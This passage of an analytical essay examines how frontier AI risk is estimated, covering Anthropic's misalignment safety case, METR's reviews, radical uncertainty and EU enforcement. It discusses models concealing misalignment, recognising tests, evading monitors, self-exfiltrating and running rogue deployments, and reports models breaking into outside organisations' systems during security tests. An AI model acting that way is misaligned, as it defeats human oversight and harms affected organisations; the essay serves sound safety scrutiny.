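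The row for severe, pervasive misalignment shows how much can hang on one entry. Anthropic makes no claim that the harm would be small, and it is only moderately confident of stopping it. So the verdict depends mostly on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist. Anthropic gives four grounds for that:

- Its experience with earlier models makes severe misalignment "unlikely".
- Its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models make it "somewhat unlikely".
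- The particular training these models had also makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- Its assessment of the finished models makes it "unlikely".

None of the four grounds is strong enough alone to justify the conclusion "very unlikely". Weaker grounds can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. But the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the finished ones both rest on staff having looked for severe misalignment and not found any, which is much weaker evidence if a model can hide it.

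### Why covert capability matters so much

For this reason, Anthropic begins its argument by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the checks staff use to evaluate and restrain them. Most of the later claims depend on this one.

Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a model has a severe hidden misalignment. If the model is bad at hiding, the tests would expose the problem nine times in ten. If the tests then come back clean (and they never raise a false alarm), the chance that the problem is there after all is

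(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.011

or about 1%. If the model is good at hiding and the tests would expose the problem only one time in ten, the same clean result leaves a chance of

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.091

or about 9%, hardly better than the 10% before testing. A model that can fool the tests can probably fool the safeguards as well. Say the safeguards fail 40% of the time against the poor hider and 90% of the time against the good one. The chance of a misalignment that nothing stops is then 0.44% in one case and 8.2% in the other, about nineteen times as high. One false premise has damaged two entries in the same row.

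The argument that safeguards would stop most harms has a similar structure. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably try many times, that monitoring would cover many of the attempts, that staff would notice at least one, and that they would then act. If monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one of twenty. But those chances aren't independent if the model can tell when it is being watched. Catching one attempt is also not enough if another succeeds and can't be undone, as when a model has copied itself to an outside computer. Anthropic addresses such cases in a separate argument.

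Finding no evidence of a problem can also mislead for ordinary reasons, such as an incomplete search. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and the access was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan left out a set of transcripts it should have included, and in August staff found a fourth incident in that set while collecting material for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

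In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low". The strongest model the report covered was Opus 4.6, and an early version of it had already broken into a real system without the company knowing. Given the model's instructions, the incident is weak evidence about its aims, but it shows that Anthropic could miss a serious event even when no model was hiding it. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad, which is reassuring, though it used Claude to review the 9.2 million suspicious ones.

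### Whether the list of pathways is complete

Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that routes to harm other than the eight pathways are unlikely to add much risk. This is the premise that would have to cover unknown unknowns. It takes up about two of 186 pages, and the support for it is essentially that staff thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and came up with these pathways. That is evidence of effort, but there would be better evidence that the list is complete if, for example, several outside teams had made their own lists without seeing Anthropic's and had found no other pathways.

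Anthropic states four limitations of the misalignment argument. The models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger. The models may also recognise when they are being tested more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These limitations are candid and concern the argument's most important premises, but none of the four headings mentions the possibility that the argument has missed a pathway.

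Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent security incidents. Anthropic also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the choice between the two ratings was a matter of judgement.

Another premise in the same report had been false for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed gap in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous uses) and, as a result, gave a worse rating to the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A safety case written during those months could have reached a wrong conclusion through valid reasoning, because it could have relied on the false premise.

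### What METR accepted and what it didn't

METR has reviewed several of these arguments, and it has tended to accept Anthropic's verdicts more readily than the reasoning behind them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about automated R&D, the danger that AI takes over research and speeds up progress more than people can handle. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

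METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low" if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field of research. This is a difficulty for using safety cases at release, since much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist then.

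Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded similarly to the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

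Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic had made a long argument about hidden aims, tests and safeguards, but the reviewers accepted its conclusion mostly because they thought the models weren't capable enough. This is another inability argument, and it covers Mythos 5, whose abilities METR's own tests had failed to bound four months earlier.

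The November review was more thorough because Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is progress at twice the pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic had said that it had not yet reached this threshold.

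Anthropic and METR disagreed over a small margin. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

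An estimate of 1.97 with any realistic margin of error can't show whether the true value is above or below 2. If the error were symmetrical, there would be nearly an even chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would make that somewhat less likely. A claim that the company had not reached the threshold therefore needed to include a number and a range. Here, leaving the number out of the public version changed what readers could conclude.

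### Objections and replies

Ziosi and colleagues correctly object that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, though defenders would say that no method can. A safety case only has to show that a system is safe enough, but the claim that unknown risks are small enough still needs support. Anthropic's two pages on the sufficiency of its threat modelling show how little support anyone can offer for that claim.

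Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers are doing them badly. In their view, most AI safety cases amount to a claim that a finished system is safe because its developer looked for problems and found none. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made choices throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and the tests before release are only one part of the case for certifying it. Without a record of such choices, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made. They want developers to start the case when development begins, log each hazard and what they did about it, and continue until the system is withdrawn.

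More of this would probably help. A developer that removes dangerous material from the training data has a reason to expect less dangerous knowledge, and the reason doesn't depend entirely on tests. But the comparison with engines is limited. An engineer knows why a thicker blade survives a bird strike and can calculate how much the extra thickness helps. Developers have much less idea which training choices produce which abilities, so a reviewer learns less from a careful record of those choices. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with such systems, and say it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

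Feakins and colleagues also raise the problem that if there is even a negligible chance that a model causes an existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite and no residual risk is acceptable. They answer with the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the person responsible stop reducing a risk when the burden of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. That person doesn't have to show that the risk is zero, but still has to estimate it, because judging the benefit of a measure requires some idea of how much harm it prevents.

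Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of this discussion is premature. She works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. For example, companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. She thinks the field first needs far more concrete evidence. Outside investigators should behave like scientists, looking for ways to test hypotheses about risk instead of checking a company's argument line by line, and they should publish enough for readers to reach their own conclusions.

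One reply is that a structured argument can help people gather evidence. When the argument states that everything depends on models being bad at hiding, investigators know what to test next. Publishing it can also bring out facts that would otherwise have stayed private. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of these reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic voluntarily revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. He adds the condition that the company isn't silently omitting the worst.

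That condition is hard to check from outside. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So readers have to trust METR's judgement on the questions where it mattered most, which is what Cotra wanted to avoid. She accepts that commercial secrets make full openness impossible.

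Defenders can also point to inability arguments, some of which cover dangers that nobody has listed. If a model can't work independently for more than a few minutes without making mistakes, it can't carry out any plan that needs a week of independent work, including plans its assessors never imagined. This is probably the strongest argument a safety case can make about unknown risks, but it doesn't cover harms that need only a short answer from the model or that a human could complete. It also gets weaker with each generation of models. In 2025 Anthropic could point to unreliability on tasks longer than tens of minutes. By June 2026 METR was relying on the judgement that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

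## The view that no meaningful total can be given

Sceptics think that nobody knows which risks make up the total for an AI system, so an assessor can't estimate that total as a probability or make a structured argument that it is low. This objection came from economics, and its supporters disagree about how much it rules out.

### From Knight to frontier AI

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can measure. Roulette involves only risk in this sense. John Maynard Keynes later gave examples of the other kind, including the price of copper in twenty years' time, and wrote, "We simply do not know." Anyone can list the possible prices, but nobody has a basis for saying how likely each one is.

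Economists mostly dropped Knight's distinction after the 1940s. Kay, who defends it, recounts its decline in *Radical Uncertainty*. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that a probability can express how strongly a person believes something. Ramsey added that people whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into bets that are certain to lose. Someone who pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, has paid £1.20 for a sure £1. By the 1960s Milton Friedman was writing that he didn't believe the distinction was valid. LeRoy and Singell later argued that Knight had shared the modern view, a reading that Kay rejects.

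Kay replies to Ramsey that rational people don't bet on most things. That is reasonable for horse races, which people can decline to bet on, but a developer with a finished model has to decide whether to deploy it.

Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, go further than Knight in a book they wrote together. They call uncertainty "resolvable" if someone can look up the answer or describe the outcomes with known probabilities. They call the rest "radical", and say that people facing it often don't even know what kinds of thing might happen. Radical uncertainty includes pandemics, which many people expected in general terms, and inventions that nobody had imagined.

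*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies this to frontier AI, using a comparison with drug regulation. A regulator who worries that a new drug damages the liver already knows what liver damage is and roughly how serious it is, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. Many of the potential harms from frontier AI have neither happened nor been seriously imagined, so an assessor has no defined harm to assign a probability to.

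### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The total residual risk combines the probability and severity of everything harmful that the system might lead to.
2. Nobody can assign probabilities without first specifying the set of possible outcomes.
3. When a developer releases a frontier model, nobody can specify that set in full.
4. So nobody can put a meaningful figure on the total residual risk.

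The definition of the total is hard to dispute, given ISO's note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. But a developer may need only an upper bound, and some upper bounds don't require a list of every risk. For example, the argument that a system is unable to carry out plans that need a week of independent work also covers plans nobody has thought of.

The premise about specifying outcomes is weaker than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues base it on a standard textbook by Patrick Billingsley, which requires probabilities to be countably additive. This means that if events can't happen together, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their separate chances, even for an infinitely long list of events. They take this to require events that someone can describe, though they note that some probability theorists, such as de Finetti, don't accept Billingsley's formulation.

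Even on Billingsley's terms, the description can be very coarse. If "A happens" is an event, so is "A doesn't happen". An assessor can therefore divide next year into two outcomes: either an incident involving the model kills more than a thousand people, or no such incident occurs. These cover every possibility, and she can write them down without knowing how such an incident could come about. The difficulty is real, but it comes from having very little evidence about how likely such an incident is, not from the mathematics.

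Carpenter and colleagues are right that nobody can anticipate every pathway to extreme harm. But this is true of even simple products such as kettles, and assessors of nuclear plants and spacecraft have also left things out. If an incomplete list made an estimate meaningless, no product would have a meaningful one. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the possible failures are in theory infinite in other fields too, but say that the set is usually manageable in practice. Their case against AI estimates must therefore be that the list of failures is missing much more for AI than in other fields, or that the size of the missing part is much harder to judge. This is plausible, but it supports the weaker conclusion that any total is unreliable, rather than meaningless.

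### "Something not on the list"

The main reply to the sceptics is to add a catch-all event to the list for anything the assessor has left out. Collman and colleagues did this with their allowance for unknown pathways, which raised the invented figure of 0.02 attacks a year to 0.078.

According to the CFA Institute's summary of their book, Kay and King argue that a person's probabilities can add up to one only if every future scenario is knowable. A catch-all category for unlisted scenarios fully answers this objection, because the probabilities then add up to one whatever the assessor has missed.

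A critical review of the book in UnHerd gives the example of a Bolivian presidential election. Forecasters at the Good Judgment Project gave four candidates chances of 27%, 31%, 16% and 23%, and left 3% for "Someone else or another outcome". The project checks its forecasters over many questions, to see whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If such unlisted outcomes happened more than 3% of the time, the forecasters could learn to give them a higher probability.

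The Bolivian catch-all has some content, however, because the question is still who will be president, and forecasters can look at how often outsiders have won elsewhere. "Some harm from this model that nobody has thought of" gives an assessor almost no information, and she has to judge its severity as well as its likelihood. Suppose the known route causes an expected loss of $2 million a year. If the catch-all has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would cost $10 million, it adds $10,000. If it has a chance of 1 in 20 and would cost $100 billion, it adds $5 billion. The phrase "something not on the list" gives her no reason to prefer either pair of numbers, yet the total depends almost entirely on which pair she picks.

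She could look for a base rate. The UnHerd review suggests estimating the chance of a global financial crisis in the next decade by starting from the two or so in the past century, which gives 20%, and adjusting from there. For unforeseen harm from a new AI model, she would first have to decide what to count. Earlier AI models, new software in general and major technologies since the steam engine would all give different rates, and none is obviously the best comparison. Records of how often testing finds new kinds of behaviour may help her estimate the likelihood of harm, but they are little help in estimating its severity.

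### Growing awareness

Philosophers and economists have studied the same problem in decisions generally. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson say that a person has limited awareness when she can't take some relevant possibility into account, either because she lacks the concept or because the possibility has slipped her mind. Her awareness can grow in two ways, which they call expansion and refinement. Suppose a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered that her rent might rise or stay the same. If she realises that the landlord might sell, she adds a new possibility, which is expansion. If she realises that interest rates matter too, she splits each of her possibilities into finer ones, which is refinement.

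In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Karni and Vierø propose one rule for how her probabilities should then change. The probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratios between them stay the same. If the tenant gave a rent rise 0.6 and no rise 0.4, and now gives a sale 0.2, the other two fall to 0.48 and 0.32. A rise is still one and a half times as likely as no rise. The rule doesn't determine what probability she should give the sale.

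Steele and Stefánsson show that it also fails as a general rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship than it did before, although you had considered both from the start. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that rationality puts no general constraint on how probabilities change when you become aware of new possibilities. The ratios between the old probabilities stay the same only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison.

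In a risk assessment, an unlisted possibility can change the existing entries in a total as well as add a new one. Suppose an assessor has judged several dangers unlikely because tests found no sign of them, and she then realises for the first time that a model might recognise a test and behave differently. Every clean result is now weaker evidence, so she should judge the dangers already on her list more likely.

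People can also expect their awareness to grow, and allow for it in advance. Steele and Stefánsson reject a catch-all that stands for every other way the world might be, because they don't see how anyone could conceive of it. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues instead that catch-alls are not defective and that the orthodox rules for revising probabilities can cope with growing awareness. Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest "subjective" catch-all for the possibilities a person suspects she has left out. An assessor could put a number on either kind of catch-all.

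Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour the plan in every scenario she can describe and still reject it because of the ones she can't. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives the scenarios she can describe a 90% chance and an average benefit of 10, gives the catch-all 10%, and counts doing nothing as zero throughout. If u is the value she puts on the catch-all, she should reject the plan when

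(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × u) < 0

which means when u is below −90. If she goes ahead, she is treating the unforeseen as no worse than that on average. A developer that releases a model makes the same kind of assumption.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the policymaker might expect bad outcomes from the catch-all, because the unforeseen results of major technologies have tended to be harmfully disruptive. This history supports giving the catch-all a negative value but offers little guidance on how large that value should be. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their approach to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and gave those consequences a value too. Steele and Stefánsson read a later version of this work as basing that value on how much the person generally likes surprises, which would be of little use for setting a safety limit.

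A more practical idea is a principle called Awareness Reflection. If the only change between now and some later date will be that you become aware of more possibilities, your probability today should equal the one you expect, on average, to have then. An assessor who puts the yearly chance of serious harm at 1%, but expects another month of looking for hazards to raise her figure to 2% on average, should say 2% today. A developer whose reviews keep raising its estimates has a good reason to add the next increase in advance. But the principle doesn't restrict what an assessor may predict, so one who expects her search to change nothing on average can stay at 1%.

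### Imagining more of the dangers

Carpenter and colleagues' remedy is to make the list longer. They sort catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, those that have been imagined but haven't happened, and those that have been observed. They aim to move events out of the first group by writing detailed stories about them instead of waiting for them to happen.

Their model is an exercise run by the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In 2024 the program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and enough radioactive caesium to contaminate an area stretching about 10 kilometres downwind. No such attack has ever happened, but the description is specific enough for an insurer to work out which of its policies would pay.

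For AI, an agency would write a story of this kind, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their estimates with the record of real events, publish the story and the new estimate, and repeat the process with another story. Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a low probability if they doubt it. Otherwise, they say, one exaggerated scenario could push the estimate above the level at which a regulator would ban or delay the technology.

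The resulting estimate adds up frequency times average loss for the observed and imagined events. Take some invented figures. Real incidents happen twice a year and cost $5 million each, which makes $10 million. The underwriters give one imagined event a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and a cost of $2 billion, and another a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $50 billion. The estimate is

10 + 20 + 50 = $80 million a year

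while an analyst who looks only at past losses gets $10 million. Carpenter and colleagues also allow for an analyst who picks up some of the imagined risk informally. If she notices a share π of it, she falls short by

(1 − π) × frequency × average loss

summed over the imagined events. With π at 0.3, she reaches $31 million and misses $49 million.

This shows what an assessor loses by leaving out the imagined events, but not that $80 million is close to the true figure. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against their own estimate, and assume that she can't estimate the imagined events better than the underwriters do. Their model allows for mistakes by the underwriters, but only mistakes that average out to zero. If the underwriters consistently guess too high, the analyst's smaller figure may be more accurate.

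The insurance exercise doesn't settle this, because it mainly involves estimating losses. Estimating the losses from a given bomb is difficult, but insurers can work from buildings, payrolls and policies. Estimating how often someone will set off such a bomb is harder, and Carpenter and colleagues' process requires a frequency estimate for every story.

Carpenter and colleagues also make simplifying mathematical assumptions, most of which they discuss. They assume that catastrophes arrive independently at a steady average rate, although real attacks may come in bursts after someone finds a new weakness. They also assume that the average loss is finite, and they leave out slow, cumulative harm. Finally, they treat the unimagined events as unaffected by what people imagine, but they worry that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose harmful actions nobody has thought of. They suggest keeping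 some of the stories secret, which would make it harder to share them with people who could improve the estimates.

The estimate omits events that nobody has imagined, however many stories the agency writes. Carpenter and colleagues leave these events out of the comparison between two analysts because neither analyst can detect them. That is fair for the comparison, but the events are still part of the residual risk. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that an analyst who has imagined a great deal may become overconfident and underestimate what remains.

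The same gap affects the decision about when to stop. In their model, the agency should keep going as long as another round is worth more than it costs. The value of that round depends heavily on what the agency expects from a catastrophe nobody has yet imagined, so it has to make a judgement about the catch-all before it can decide that the list is long enough.

The stories may be useful even if the probability estimates are poor. In one of them, an attacker uses an AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The story suggests precautions, such as watching for the first suspicious requests to the AI and then checking laboratories for the materials. A government could take these without settling how likely the attack is.

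### How much the sceptics rule out

Kay claims that no number has any meaning under radical uncertainty. He thinks it makes no sense to ask, before or after the event, how likely it was that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. He particularly criticizes simulations that run made-up inputs many times, writing that "different guesstimates of the same thing do not constitute a probability distribution." This criticism fairly applies to Murray and colleagues, who pooled their experts' guesses about cyberattacks. But Kay accepts that simulations can show the range of possible outcomes and which inputs matter most.

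The forecasting record counts against the strong claim. According to the UnHerd review, the Good Judgment Project's best teams consistently beat intelligence analysts at predicting political and other events by giving numbers and checking them. Kay and King reply that such questions are well defined and can't allow for something totally different happening. That reply is too sweeping, given the 3% in the Bolivian forecast, but it has some force for AI catastrophes, because there is no long series of them to check a forecaster against.

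Carpenter and colleagues make the weak claim, that a number is meaningful but covers only the listed scenarios. They build an estimator and describe it as covering only the risk that their process can identify. They sometimes sound as if they agree with Kay, as when they write that "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning" when the set of outcomes is indeterminate. Knight's original distinction doesn't commit anyone to either claim about unlisted events, since it concerns outcomes that someone can name but can't measure.

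The weak claim is much easier to defend. On this view, the invented figure of 0.02 attacks a year is a reasonable estimate for one route if its inputs are sound, and it is misleading only when someone presents it as the risk of the whole system. The surprise party example is a reason for some caution even here, because a possibility missing from the list can also change the estimates for the listed ones.

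Kay wants decision-makers to choose an option that will hold up reasonably well if something unexpected happens, rather than look for the best one. He points to engineers, who build systems in separate parts so that one can fail without bringing down the rest, and who leave more tolerance than seems necessary. For an AI developer, this would favour releases it can reverse. If an unforeseen danger appears, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one it has published for anyone to download. Withdrawing a model limits the harm only if somebody notices the danger in time, and it doesn't help with harm that has already become irreversible.

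## The view that estimates hold only under stated conditions and for a limited time

Supporters of conditional estimates argue that if a developer can withdraw a model, the estimate of its residual risk only has to hold until the next check. They accept that an estimate covers only the listed routes to harm, and add that it applies only to a particular system, with particular tools, users and safeguards, until a set date or an event that calls for a review. A lift certificate is similar. It covers one lift carrying up to a stated load until the next inspection, and it doesn't cover that lift after the owner fits a bigger motor.

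### What a dated estimate has to contain

In the worked example from the first section, a safeguard reduced the expected number of successful attacks to 0.02 a year. A conditional version of that estimate might read like this:

> From 1 January to 30 June, version 3 of this model adds about 0.02 successful attacks a year by this route. The model runs on the company's own computers. Registered users can let it search the web but not run code. The filter stops at least 80% of attempts. The estimate lapses if any of these conditions changes, if people make more than ten attempts a year, or if a test puts the chance of passing the third step above 0.1.

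Each condition must hold for one of the estimate's inputs to remain valid. The estimate may still be wrong, but an outsider can check whether it still applies, which nobody can do with a figure of 0.02 given without conditions.

Some developers already publish part of this in model cards and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations. According to Ziosi and colleagues, adoption is uneven. The assessor also has to decide what counts as part of the system. If another company builds the model into a product that runs code, the estimate above doesn't cover that product.

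The words "by this route" matter too, because the conditions do nothing about a route that the assessor missed.

### The safety margin in the EU's Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns this approach into a procedure. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (available in the Future of Life Institute's copy) covers the most advanced models and was drafted by independent experts for the European Commission.

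Signatories define tiers for each serious risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and has to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for:

- growth in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment
- errors in the assessment, for example because the tests got too little out of the model or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past
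- failing safeguards, including ones that people get around or switch off.

The chapter doesn't set the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate".

Suppose the acceptable limit in the worked example is 0.05 successful attacks a year. The estimate of 0.02 is well below it. But the assessor thinks that better tools could make attackers four times as likely to pass the third step, which would raise that chance from 0.1 to 0.4. The figure to compare with the limit is then

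2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

and the system fails, although today's estimate is less than half the limit.

The developer could respond by improving the safeguard to stop 87.5% of attempts instead of 80%, which would lower the figure to exactly 0.05. Alternatively, it could shorten the period the estimate covers. If the fourfold gain builds up steadily over a year, the risk doubles every six months. The risk reaches 0.04 after six months and crosses the limit after about eight, so the developer could defend a release for six months but not for a year. With an eightfold gain over the year, the risk would cross the limit after little more than five months. Real gains are probably less smooth, since somebody could release a much better tool the day after the assessment.

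It is also unclear how to combine the allowances. If the safeguard weakens to 60% at the same time as the fourfold gain, the figure is 0.16. An assessor who assumes the worst about everything at once will reject almost any system, but one who considers each problem separately will miss the case where a single new tool both strengthens the attack and gets past the filter.

The arithmetic requires a numerical estimate, but under the chapter a developer may instead give a score such as "moderate". The margin can then only be something like the distance to the next tier.

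Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk and gives details of the safety margin. The report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer has to update the report when one of those conditions occurs, when the model gets more tools or computing power, after a serious incident, or when better test methods cast doubt on the old results. It must finish the update before releasing any deliberate change to the model. The developer also generally has to produce a new report every six months for its most capable models.

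### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. The Commission says it can demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to begin with technical discussions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this as the first such statement about specific incidents. Those incidents involved AI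 agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over them, and that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

The Commission has the power to withdraw a model, but by late November it was still mostly gathering information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there were and how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

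### Turning a risk limit into a capability limit

A company could decide each release by comparing the estimated risk with a limit, as regulators in other industries often do. In British nuclear power, for instance, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to decide releases this way, and that a model's capabilities are easier to test than its risk.

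They recommend that companies first set a limit on the risk and then use a risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed it. When a model is ready, the company mainly checks its capabilities against that level. In the worked example, two attempts a year get past the safeguard and the first two steps have a combined chance of 0.1. If p is the chance of passing the third step, the limit requires

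2 × 0.1 × p ≤ 0.05

so p can be at most 0.25. Allowing for a fourfold gain after release, the measured chance can be at most 0.0625. The model's measured chance is 0.1, so it fails here too.

The verdict has to be the same because the arithmetic is the same, but people make the uncertain judgements earlier. The company chooses the limit and the risk model before it has a finished product that it badly wants to sell. On release day, it compares a test result with a number it has already written down. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, makes a related argument for risk tiers, which is that having to define an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

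But the capability limit also depends on the other inputs. If people make a hundred attempts a year instead of ten, the limit on p falls from 0.25 to 0.025, and a company still using the old limit would approve models with p up to ten times the new limit. Capability limits therefore need review dates as much as risk estimates do. Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them, partly because a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

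### Keeping the assessment up to date

Safety cases can also have conditions and dates. In 2024 Carlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases, borrowing methods from the makers of self-driving cars. The developer links the claims in its argument to indicators that it can keep measuring after release. When an indicator moves outside its permitted range, software shows which claims depend on it, and staff revise those claims. For the filter in the worked example, the indicator might be the share of simulated attacks it stops each week. If that share falls from 80% to 70%, the estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.03, and staff need to review the claim that the risk stays within the limit, even though the model has not changed.

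This is more practical than rewriting a long document from scratch, but it works only for claims linked to a measurement. A claim such as "we have considered every important route to harm" has no obvious indicator.

Some of the conditions concern the company more than any one model. The danger from a model that a company uses internally depends on the permissions staff give it and how closely they monitor it. The company may use the model for months before releasing it, or never release it. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR (2025) announced that it would assess companies periodically instead of concentrating on single models.

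The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they might try to start one, and whether the safeguards would stop them.

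METR concluded that between 16 February and 16 March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, warned readers that the conclusion would go out of date, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. This is close to what supporters of conditional estimates want, because the conclusion is limited to a named danger at four named companies during a particular month.

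### What the companies have promised

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly fall well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and without that limit a safety margin has little meaning. They often scored low because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

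Stelling and colleagues also expect companies to check their safeguards throughout a model's life, because better scaffolding can make old safeguards inadequate even if the model doesn't change. They count continuous monitoring as part of "risk treatment", where the median score was 21%. Many companies promise only to act "as appropriate", and some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

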